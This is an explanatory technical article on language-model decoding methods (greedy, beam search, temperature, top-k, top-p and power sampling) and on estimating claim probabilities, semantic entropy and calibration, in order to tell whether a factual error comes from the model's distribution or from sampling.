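# Decoding and factual error in language models: telling faults of the learned distribution from faults of sampling

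## How a language model's predictions become text

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. A separate procedure, called decoding, turns the model's probabilities into text. It picks one piece, appends it to the existing text, runs the model again on the longer text, and picks the next piece. Some of the resulting sentences are false, and they are usually as fluent as the true ones. To find out what went wrong in a false sentence, one has to know what the model and the decoding procedure each do.

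### From scores to probabilities

The pieces are tokens: words, parts of words, punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of them, typically tens of thousands or more. As Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, sets out, the network computes one real number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular, so a formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

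$$P(v \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them add up to 1.

An invented model is given the prompt "The capital of Washington State is". The example assumes, unrealistically, that only four continuations matter and that each is a single token. Their logits are 2.30 for Olympia, 1.79 for Seattle, 1.10 for Spokane and 0 for Tacoma. The exponentials of these logits are about 10, 6, 3 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 20, gives probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. Olympia is the right answer, but Seattle is the largest city and many people think it is the capital.

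The probability of a longer text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one computed with all the earlier tokens in place:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(w_t \mid \text{prompt}, w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

If the invented model gives a comma probability 0.40 after "Olympia", the two-token continuation "Olympia," has probability 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20. These products shrink quickly as a text gets longer. Ten tokens at 0.50 each have a combined probability of about one in a thousand. A model's predictive distribution is the set of probabilities it assigns to every possible next token, and therefore to every possible text, after a given prompt.

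### Base models and post-trained models

The probabilities come from training. Developers show the network an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters so that the tokens which actually came next get higher probability. Nothing else enters into it. As Aboulalaâ points out, no term in this objective refers to the world, so a high probability marks a continuation as typical of the training text, which is a different thing from correct. (Some critics conclude from this that language models are indifferent to truth.)

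A model that has had only this training is a base model. Given a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions, since both occur on web pages. Developers train it further to make a usable assistant. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) distinguishes two common methods: supervised training on examples of instructions and good responses, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs according to human or synthetic feedback. Practically every chatbot is a post-trained model, meaning one that has had this further training.

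Post-training changes the predictive distribution substantially, partly by narrowing it. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026), training on instructions lowered two measures of next-token uncertainty in all 12 comparisons of a base model with its tuned version. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, found lower entropy (less spread) in the tuned model's answers in every pair it measured. Sometimes a single number took nearly all the probability. That number differed between models, and the base model's probabilities did not indicate which it would be.

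That last detail matters more than the narrowing, I would say, if it carries over from picking numbers to recalling facts.

Post-training could then raise the probability of Olympia from 0.50 to 0.95, or it could raise Seattle's to 0.95 instead, in which case the model would usually give the wrong city.

### Five ways to pick a token

Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token. On the Washington prompt it returns Olympia every time.

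Beam search looks further ahead by keeping a fixed number of partial texts (the beam width). It extends each by one token, keeps the most probable results, and repeats. Suppose that the most likely token after "Olympia" is a comma, with probability 0.40, because sentences about Olympia continue in many ways, while a full stop has probability 0.90 after "Seattle". A beam search of width 2 keeps both cities after the first step. After the second, it ranks "Seattle." at 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27 above "Olympia," at 0.20. If it stops there, it returns the false answer, even though the model gave Olympia the higher probability as a city. The search has worked correctly, because "Seattle." is the more probable two-token text.

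Both procedures are deterministic, so the same model and prompt give the same text each time. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, recommends them for that reason when consistency matters, as in formal documents. The alternative is sampling, which means drawing the next token at random. Pure sampling uses the model's probabilities unchanged, so the invented model names the wrong city half the time.

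Most systems that sample also reshape the probabilities first. Temperature does it by dividing every logit by a number $T$ before the softmax:

$$P_T(v) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

This is the same as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling. At $T = 0.5$ the weights 10, 6, 3 and 1 become their squares, 100, 36, 9 and 1, and Olympia's share rises to about 0.68. At $T = 2$ the weights become their square roots, and Olympia's share falls to about 0.38. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

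Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, removes the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. With $p = 0.9$, Olympia and Seattle reach only 0.80, so nucleus sampling also keeps Spokane, which brings the total to 0.95, and removes Tacoma.

| Decoding | Olympia | Seattle | Spokane | Tacoma | Chance of a false answer |
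| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure sampling | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.47 |

(Rows may miss 1 by a hundredth because of rounding.)

These settings can be combined. By convention, temperature is applied before truncation, so it can change which tokens truncation keeps. At temperature 0.5, top-p 0.9 keeps only Olympia and Seattle. At temperature 2, the top three cities have a combined probability of only 0.88, so the same top-p setting keeps all four.

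Temperature, top-k and top-p never change the ranking of tokens by probability. They can make the most likely token more or less dominant, and they can remove unlikely tokens, but they cannot make Olympia more likely than Seattle if the model ranks Seattle higher.

### Why the most probable text is bad text

Most systems avoid greedy decoding because of how it performs on longer texts, although it looks like the obvious choice from that table.

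Holtzman, Buys and colleagues ran the classic experiment in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). They used GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model with 762 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. They prompted it with openings of up to 40 tokens from web documents outside its training data and generated 5,000 passages of at most 200 tokens. Then they compared each decoder's output with human-written text.

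| Source of the text | Passages ending in a loop | Perplexity | HUSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 0.28% | 12.38 | – |
| Greedy | 73.66% | 1.50 | – |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 | – |
| Pure sampling | 0.22% | 22.73 | 0.67 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 | 0.79 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 0.28% | 13.82 | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 | 0.97 |

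A loop is a phrase that repeats at least three times at the end of a passage. Greedy decoding ended in a loop nearly three-quarters of the time. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under the model. A perplexity of 1.50 corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 0.67 per token, and the human value of 12.38 corresponds to about 0.08. HUSE is a combined score for quality and diversity, and higher is better. It is based on how well a classifier can separate human from machine text, given the model's probabilities and people's ratings of how typical each passage is.

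Beam search's faults are unlikely to come from failing to find good high-probability texts. Judging by perplexity, human text is far less probable than beam search's output, so a more thorough search would move further from human text. With beam widths of 64 and more, the highest-scoring continuation of one prompt was to stop immediately. Holtzman and colleagues found that each repetition of a phrase raises the probability of the next one, which sustains the loops.

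Aboulalaâ uses a biased coin to illustrate why the most probable text is so unlike real text. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, yet it turns up only about once in 38,000 tries. An ordinary sequence has around ten tails in unpredictable positions. Human writing similarly mixes predictable words with surprising ones. Holtzman and colleagues also conjecture, but did not test, that people avoid stating the obvious, which would make maximally predictable prose unnatural in any language.

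Pure sampling has the opposite problem. The softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, and the small probabilities of tens of thousands of bad candidates add up. If they total 3% at each step, which is Aboulalaâ's figure, a 500-token text will almost certainly include at least one bad token, and the model has to continue from that mistake. In one of the 2019 samples, a news story about stranded whales mentions a "umidauda migration", apparently using "umidauda" as the name of a bird species.

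Nucleus sampling was the remedy that Holtzman and colleagues proposed.

Nucleus sampling removes the tail of the distribution. Unlike top-k, it keeps few tokens where the model's probabilities are concentrated and many where they are spread out. It scored best on HUSE, though the researchers had to adjust the truncated decoders before scoring them. These decoders at first scored near zero because HUSE gives a very low score to any decoder that assigns most tokens zero probability, so the researchers mixed some of the original distribution back in.

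The finding still holds for newer models. In *Decoding Decoded*, Garces Arias, Li and colleagues (2024) used seven models of 1.5 to 11 billion parameters to generate 2.2 million continuations of news, Wikipedia and fiction prompts. Human text scored 93 for lexical diversity and top-p sampling at 0.95 scored 88, while beam search never scored above 13.

### A remedy for dullness

None of these measurements measures whether the text is true. Repetition, perplexity and diversity are properties of the wording, and HUSE's raters judged how typical a passage was. Holtzman and colleagues remark that the nucleus sample of the whale story drifts from whales to petrels as if they were the same animals, yet nucleus sampling still came out best. Garces Arias and colleagues included news among their domains, but they too scored the text for fluency, coherence, diversity and resemblance to human writing.

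*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proved that cutting off tokens below a probability threshold can ensure that every token drawn has nonzero "true probability", meaning its probability in the language the model imitates. This result does not guarantee factual accuracy, although it can sound as if it does. People sometimes mistakenly write that Seattle is the capital of Washington, so "Seattle" has nonzero true probability in that sentence.

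The case for sampling also depends on the kind of text one wants. Aboulalaâ argues that if a continuation is correct in 45% of contexts like the present one, a model should write it 45% of the time, because always writing it would over-represent it. This seems reasonable for the first line of a story but not for the capital of Washington, where the context settles the answer and the other 55% would be mistakes. Holtzman and colleagues make a related distinction. Their results concern open-ended generation. In what they call directed generation, such as translation, the input determines most of the output and beam search does much less harm. A short factual question seems closer to directed generation, so the best-known argument for random sampling is weakest roughly where factual accuracy matters most.

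Sampling nevertheless became the general default. *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling* (Zhou, Keuper and Fritz, 2025) describes it as widely adopted and intended to balance diversity and quality. Developers of post-trained models still warn against too little randomness. Alibaba's documentation for its Qwen3 models rules out greedy decoding in reasoning mode because of "endless repetitions", and recommends temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95 and top-k 20. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* recommends a temperature of 1.0 and warns that lower values can cause looping.

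How much the choice of decoder matters depends on the model. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that the performance of post-trained models typically varied by less than 10% between near-greedy settings and high temperatures, while that of base models varied by up to 31%. This fits the narrowing described above, since most decoders will pick a token that has nearly all the probability.

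Some companies have since withdrawn these settings. In July 2026 Google announced that its interface would ignore temperature, top-p and top-k for Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and that later models would reject requests containing them. Anthropic tells developers to leave all three out when they use Claude Fable 5.2. These systems still perform decoding, but the customer no longer controls it. The probabilities can also be unavailable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report an error message that reasoning models do not support them. Studying the two steps separately will often require a model whose weights are public.

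### Two sources of a false sentence

Factuality is how well generated claims agree with the facts, regardless of what the model has learned. *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation* (Lee, Ping and colleagues, 2022) measured it against Wikipedia and found that top-p sampling can harm it. The benchmark TruthfulQA uses "truthfulness" in a narrower sense, to mean not repeating popular misconceptions. Factuality and truthfulness can diverge. Larger models did better on Lee and colleagues' test, although the TruthfulQA results had suggested that larger models do worse on misconceptions.

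A second invented model swaps the probabilities of the top two cities, giving Seattle 0.50 and Olympia 0.30, and leaves the rest unchanged. Under pure sampling, it gives a false answer 70% of the time, compared with 50% for the first model. Lowering the temperature to 0.5, which cut the first model's rate to 32%, raises the second model's rate to 75%, and greedy decoding raises it to 100%.

Reducing the randomness of sampling therefore repairs one model and makes the other worse. When the first model answers "Seattle", the draw is at fault, because the right city had the highest probability but the decoder picked another. When the second model gives the same answer, the probabilities are at fault, and the remedy has to change them or at least bring in information that the ranking of the tokens does not contain. The two answers look alike, so a reader can't tell from a false sentence alone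 whether the error came from the probabilities or from the draw.

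## Working out how probable a claim is under the model

To tell whether a false "Seattle" came from the model's probabilities or from the random draw, we need to know how much probability the model gave to each claim. This was easy in the Washington example because every city was a single token. A real model assigns probabilities to strings, and many strings can make the same claim. "Olympia", "It's Olympia" and "The capital is Olympia" each have their own probability, and the model does not add them together.

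The claim probability is that sum: the total probability of all the wordings that state the same claim in answer to a given prompt. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, write it as

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $c$ is the set of all strings with a particular meaning, and $p(s \mid x)$ is the usual product of token probabilities.

Suppose an invented model gets the question "What is the capital of Washington State?" and can give only seven answers.

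| Full answer | Probability | Claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle. | 0.32 | Seattle |
| Olympia. | 0.24 | Olympia |
| It's Olympia. | 0.16 | Olympia |
| The capital is Olympia. | 0.12 | Olympia |
| Spokane. | 0.08 | Spokane |
| It's Seattle. | 0.05 | Seattle |
| The capital is Seattle. | 0.03 | Seattle |

The most probable string is false, but the true claim is the most probable claim, because the three Olympia strings add up to 0.52, the three Seattle strings to 0.40, and Spokane has 0.08. Greedy decoding still chooses "Seattle", since the first-word probabilities are 0.32 for "Seattle", 0.24 for "Olympia", 0.21 for "It's", 0.15 for "The" and 0.08 for "Spokane". An exhaustive search for the most probable string would also return "Seattle". As in the earlier beam search example, decoding produces the false claim without any randomness, although that claim is only the second most probable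 under the model.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named the effect in *Surface Form Competition*. Different strings for the same idea compete for a fixed amount of probability, so an idea with many common wordings can score below one with a single dominant wording. Their example is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with the options a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may correctly favour some sort of bath but put most of its probability on "bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving "whirlpool bath" behind "puddle".

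### Which wordings make the same claim

To decide which strings belong together, Kuhn and colleagues use two-way entailment, which treats two answers as having the same meaning if each implies the other, given the question. The question is needed because an answer such as "Olympia" implies nothing on its own but is a full claim in reply to a question about capitals. They used a small classifier to make these judgements and checked it against 300 pairs that they labelled by hand. It agreed with their labels on 92.7% of pairs for trivia questions and 95.5% for questions about a passage.

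The rule can count two answers as different claims when one only adds detail to the other. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a question about when a British satellite broadcaster launched its digital service. Some of the model's answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The date implies the year but the year doesn't imply the date, so the procedure counted two claims and the model looked uncertain when it wasn't. Whether these should count as one claim depends on what the person asking needed. No general rule settles that, so two careful people can assign different claim probabilities to the same false sentence.

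Nobody can list every wording of a claim either, so all the methods below estimate the sum from some of its terms or replace it with something easier to measure.

### Scoring a list of candidates

If the plausible answers are known in advance, one can feed each of them to the model and read off its probability. This takes little compute and is exact for the strings on the list, but the estimate of a claim's probability is wrong to the extent that the list leaves out wordings of that claim. For example, with only "Olympia." and "Seattle." on the list, the invented model appears to favour Seattle.

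*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that missing wordings cannot change which option wins if their total probability is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Here the gap is 0.08 and the missing wordings have a total probability of 0.44, so they could change the result.

An answer's probability shrinks with every token, which puts long answers at a further disadvantage. The usual correction is length normalisation, which averages the log-probability over the tokens and so ranks answers by the geometric mean of their token probabilities. Counting each word and each full stop as one token, "Olympia." scores $\sqrt{0.24} \approx 0.490$ and "The capital is Seattle." scores $0.03^{1/5} \approx 0.496$. The model would write the true answer 24% of the time and the false one only 3% of the time, but the false one scores slightly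 higher because most of its words are easy to predict. Normalised scores also don't add up to 1, so summing them over wordings doesn't give the probability of a claim.

Normalisation helps on some tasks and hurts on others. Holtzman and colleagues found that it raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on choosing the right ending for a passage, but lowered it from 73.5% to 67.0% on easy school science questions. Their own method divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". A rare wording like "whirlpool bath" can then score well if the question makes it much more likely, so the score doesn't measure how often the model would give that answer. The method raised accuracy on one set of science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%, but did worse than the raw probability on the passage endings.

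Another method is to list the options in the prompt, label them with letters, and read the probability of each letter. Each option is then represented by a single token, so different wordings no longer compete for probability. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, consider this essential for getting sensible probabilities on multiple-choice questions. But the model then only has to compare the listed options, so the probability of the letter next to "Olympia" can be far from the probability that the model would name Olympia without seeing them. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both dropped markedly, and even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose that option too rarely.

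### Drawing answers and counting them

The direct method is to let the model answer $N$ times, group the answers by meaning and count. If a claim has probability $p$, its share of the draws has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

For Olympia, at 0.52, the standard error is 0.16 with 10 draws and 0.05 with 100. Ten draws are nearly useless for telling 0.52 from 0.40, because Seattle would appear more often than Olympia in about 28% of such experiments. It takes about 250 draws for the gap between the two cities to be twice its standard error. A claim with a probability of 0.05 fails to appear in ten draws about 60% of the time.

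The draws have to come from the model's own distribution, at temperature 1 and with no truncation. At any other setting, the count reflects a reshaped distribution. Where the provider controls the settings, as Google now does for some Gemini models, outsiders can measure only the distribution as the provider has reshaped it.

A large advantage of counting is that it works for models that reason at length before they answer. Such a model can reach "Olympia" through an enormous number of chains of reasoning, and the claim probability includes all of them. No list of candidates can cover every chain, but sampling accounts for them automatically.

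A cheaper version is available if the token probabilities are. Sun and Zhang (2025), in *From Model Choice to Model Belief*, look in each run for the token that settles the answer, and record the probabilities of all the alternatives at that point instead of only the one drawn. In the invented model, a run that has begun "The capital is" gives 0.80 for Olympia and 0.20 for Seattle, whichever it goes on to write. They proved that the average of these readings has the same expected value as the count and never a larger variance. For the invented model, the standard error with ten runs falls from 0.16 to 0.06. In their own application, simulated shoppers choosing between products at different prices, the method needed about a twentieth of the computation. It does require a set of mutually exclusive alternatives fixed beforehand. (They call the quantity "model belief", and whether a number like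 this deserves the word is a separate question.)

Some decoders also change the probabilities, and a score taken from the changed probabilities can be much less informative. *Decoding Uncertainty* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2025) tested how well an answer's probability separates good answers from bad ones, on a scale where 100 is a perfect ranking. For a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on trivia questions, the result was 63 under greedy decoding and 16 under contrastive decoding, which scores tokens by how much more probable a stronger model makes them than a weaker one.

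### Asking the model whether the answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues showed the model a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. They used the probability the model assigned to "(A)", which they call P(True). This avoids the problem of different wordings, because the reply is one token however the proposed answer is phrased.

Without worked examples in the prompt, the method did poorly, and the probabilities a model gave its own answers typically stayed close to 50%. Including twenty examples improved the calibration. Showing the model five of its own answers to the question before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short. The researchers suggest that a model's own mistakes are harder for it to judge than mistakes from other sources, because it generates only mistakes that it already rates as plausible.

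P(True) is an estimate of whether an answer is correct, and it makes a poor stand-in for claim probability. The invented model could give Olympia a claim probability of 0.52 and a P(True) of 0.9. It could also give Seattle a P(True) of 0.7, since the two numbers come from separate prompts and nothing forces them to add up to 1. For diagnosis the disagreement is the interesting part. A model that writes "Seattle" and then gives it a low P(True) has some information that its first answer didn't use. (Internal probes, which read a model's hidden states instead of its output, look for the same sort of discrepancy.)

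### Semantic entropy

Sometimes one only wants to know whether the model is settled on an answer. Entropy, or spread, is zero if one outcome has all the probability and rises as others share it. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the claims, computed after the wordings have gone into groups:

$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\log p(c \mid x)$$

Kuhn and colleagues illustrate semantic entropy with the capital of France. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 whether it is computed over strings or claims. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy over strings is still 0.94, but the semantic entropy, which is computed over claims, falls to 0.33 because "Paris" and "It's Paris" make the same claim, with a combined probability of 0.9.

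Semantic entropy detected errors well at first. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question from post-trained models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, using four sets of factual questions and one of arithmetic problems. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for the ordinary entropy of the strings. They extended the method to biographies by splitting each one into single factual claims, having a model write questions that each claim would answer, and then drawing new answers to those questions. Any long text needs a step like this, because a sentence within a paragraph has no claim probability until one specifies the question it answers.

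Semantic entropy can't detect an error that the model makes every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this, and newer results suggest that such errors are common. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 and three other models on seven benchmarks. Depending on the benchmark, all the draws fell into a single group for 39% to 99% of the questions that produced false answers, which makes semantic entropy exactly zero. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62, which is at best weak, since 0.5 is chance.

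The grouping probably explains some of that. Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their numerical representations instead of by entailment, and the 99% comes from financial summaries full of easily confused names. On that benchmark, a score that used the degrees of similarity instead of grouping answers reached 0.750 for GPT-5.4, compared with 0.492 for standard semantic entropy. So the answers did differ, and the grouping hid the differences. But that doesn't obviously explain the results on the other benchmarks. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, the ungrouped score reached only 0.549.

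### Sharpening tokens, strings or claims

If the true claim leads with probability 0.52, lowering the temperature may not make it win more often, because temperature sharpens the distribution one token at a time. Power sampling instead raises the probability of each complete answer to a power $\alpha$ and then rescales once. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, say it is a common misconception that the two methods are equivalent.

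The difference shows up at the first word. Temperature $1/\alpha$ adds up the probabilities of everything that could follow a word and then raises the total to the power $\alpha$. Power sampling raises each complete answer to the power $\alpha$ and then adds:

$$\text{temperature: } \Big(\sum_{\text{endings}} p\Big)^{\alpha} \qquad\qquad \text{power: } \sum_{\text{endings}} p^{\alpha}$$

Take $\alpha = 2$ and the word "It's", which leads to Olympia with 0.16 and to Seattle with 0.05. Temperature gives it a weight of $0.21^2 = 0.0441$. Power sampling gives it $0.16^2 + 0.05^2 = 0.0281$. "Seattle." has only one ending, so its weight is $0.32^2 = 0.1024$ either way. Power sampling therefore penalises openings that leave several endings possible. Working through both steps, with all the remaining tokens certain, gives these totals:

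| What gets sharpened | Olympia | Seattle | Spokane |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Each token (temperature 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Each complete string (power 2) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Each claim (power 2) | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

Only sharpening the distribution over claims reliably favours the most probable claim, and no ordinary decoder does this. The closest approximation is to sample many answers and take the most common one. Sharpening the distribution over strings makes surface form competition worse, and at power 4 the probability of Olympia falls to 0.28.

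This matters less on reasoning problems, where power sampling has its best results. Karan and Du approximate power sampling by repeatedly rewriting a text from a random position onwards and accepting or rejecting the new version according to how probable the whole text is. With the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 49.6% with pure sampling, 69.0% at temperature 0.25 and 74.8% with power sampling at $\alpha = 4$. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning on similar problems reached 78.5%. Lowering the temperature gave most of the gain over pure sampling. Power sampling added about six points more, but required generating nearly nine times as many tokens. *Power-SMC* (2026) and *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) both propose ways to sample from the same distribution with less overhead.

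When sharpening strings helps at all is a question with an exact answer. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, proved that if $P$ is the chance of a correct response at exponent $\alpha$, then

$$\frac{dP}{d\alpha} = P(1-P)\,\delta$$

where $\delta$ is the average log-probability of correct responses minus that of incorrect ones, both taken under the distribution as sharpened so far. More sharpening helps when correct responses are the more probable strings on average, and does harm when they aren't. In the limit only the single most probable correct string and the single most probable incorrect one matter, which for the invented model means that Seattle wins. On 20 mathematics problems Xiao and colleagues found that the best exponent differed from problem to problem. Even the best fixed choice lost 13 percentage points of accuracy, on average,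 against picking the best of the five exponents they tried for each problem.

Karan and Du tested mainly mathematics, code and science questions, as did Xiao and colleagues. Karan and Du also included general requests, such as film reviews and emails, and used an automated judge to score the responses for helpfulness. Both groups leave open how well power sampling works on plain factual recall, where a popular mistake may well be the shortest and most probable string.

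### How well the probabilities match accuracy

A claim's probability under the model is more useful if it is calibrated, meaning that claims with a probability of 0.9 are right about 90% of the time. Post-training tends to damage calibration.

The early evidence comes from multiple-choice questions. Kadavath and colleagues found their larger base models well calibrated when the answer options were labelled with letters. A version trained with human feedback looked badly calibrated, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests. The training had apparently made the probabilities too extreme without changing their order much. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the same pattern, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still cites that report as evidence that post-training can hurt calibration while improving accuracy. GPT-4 was still much better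 calibrated than GPT-3.5. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), answers to US medical licensing questions to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers at a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

Those numbers are probabilities of letters. The best evidence on claims in free text comes from Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. They drew 50 answers per question at temperature 1, grouped them by meaning, and compared the largest group's share of the answers with how often that group was right. They tested more than 650 combinations of model, answer style and question set, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four question sets were factual, including SimpleQA, whose questions are deliberately hard.

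Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, in single words and in full sentences alike, and even below a billion parameters. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Three versions of one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model help to locate the damage: the base model and a version trained only on example responses were fairly well calibrated, and a version that had also had training on preferences between responses was much worse. Reasoning before answering upset calibration too. On school mathematics, base models that reasoned were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right but had well under 100% of the draws. (Why ordinary training should produce calibrated claims at all has a partial explanation in theory, which also implies that a calibrated model must sometimes be wrong.)

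Chatbots are post-trained and increasingly reason before they answer, so they fall outside the conditions under which Nakkiran and colleagues found reliable calibration. A claim probability of 0.95 from a chatbot means that it would nearly always make the same claim, but is weaker evidence that the claim is true.

Even good calibration only describes averages. Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *ProbabilityBench* that a forecaster who always reports the overall rate counts as perfectly calibrated. If half the answers in a test are right, a model that assigns each one a probability of 0.5 is also perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help identify the wrong ones.

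### The same claim after another prompt

Olympia is certainly the capital of Washington. The 0.52 is the probability that this model, given this prompt, writes an answer that names Olympia, so it can change with the prompt even though the fact does not.

Some of the changes are unrelated to the question. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reports that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the identical answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier tests of these models all used the chat format, in which user and assistant turns alternate, so they could not separate miscalibration due to the model from miscalibration due to the format.

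Someone investigating a particular false sentence therefore needs to measure the probability after exactly the text that preceded it: the system's hidden instructions, the earlier conversation, any documents in the prompt and, for a claim late in a long answer, the model's own previous sentences. A clean restatement of the question is easier to test, but it can make the true claim clearly more probable than the false one even if it wasn't in the original conversation.

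## Deciding whether a false claim came from the distribution or from the sampling

A false claim is a sampling-induced error if the true claim had the highest claim probability, and an error of the distribution if it did not.

To find out which it was, start from the exact text that came before the false claim:

1. Generate the greedy answer.
2. Draw many answers at temperature 1 with no truncation, and group them by meaning.
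3. Compare the true claim's share of the draws with the share of the most common false claim.

Somebody has to know the right answer already, so this test can explain errors but can't detect them.

The greedy answer and the count usually agree. If the true claim leads the count but the greedy answer is false, the likely reason is that several wordings split the true claim's probability. This is still a sampling-induced error, even though greedy decoding is not random.

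### Three distributions

Suppose every claim has a single one-token wording, so that sharpening the distribution over tokens also sharpens the distribution over claims. Asked for the capital of Washington State, one model gives Olympia a probability of 0.7 and Seattle 0.3. Another gives Seattle 0.6, Olympia 0.3 and Spokane 0.1. A third model, asked for the birthday of someone who barely appears in its training data, gives each of 365 dates the same probability.

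| Claim probabilities | Errors, pure sampling | Errors, temperature 0.5 | Errors, greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Olympia 0.7, Seattle 0.3 | 30% | 16% | 0% |
| Seattle 0.6, Olympia 0.3, Spokane 0.1 | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| 365 dates, 1/365 each | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

At temperature 0.5, the squared probabilities are 0.49 and 0.09 where Olympia leads, so Seattle's share falls to 0.09/0.58, or about 16%. Where Seattle leads, the squares are 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and the two false cities together rise to 0.37/0.46, or about 80%. Squaring 365 equal numbers leaves them equal. Greedy decoding has to break a 365-way tie, so over many such people it gets about one birthday in 365 right, like every other method. (For some facts even a well-trained model can hardly avoid this.)

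Sharpening helps only when the true claim is already the most probable, and average scores can hide this. On a test with equal numbers of Olympia-led and Seattle-led questions, pure sampling is right half the time, since (0.7 + 0.3)/2 = 0.5, and so is greedy decoding, since (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Greedy decoding raises accuracy from 0.7 to 1 on the Olympia-led questions and lowers it from 0.3 to 0 on the Seattle-led ones, so the two changes cancel in the average.

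Clear cases need few draws. If Olympia has probability 0.7, ten draws put it ahead 85% of the time, tied 10% and behind 5%. For the birthday, ten draws give ten different dates 88% of the time, which is easy to recognise.

### How often the true claim leads

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, ran something very close to this test. They asked three post-trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels. For each question they generated the greedy answer and drew 1,000 more at temperature 1, and another language model marked the answers. Averaged over the three models, the results were:

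| Way of answering | Questions answered correctly |
| --- | --- |
| One of the 1,000 answers, picked at random | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Most common of the 1,000 answers | 22.0% |
| At least one right answer among the 1,000 | 44.3% |

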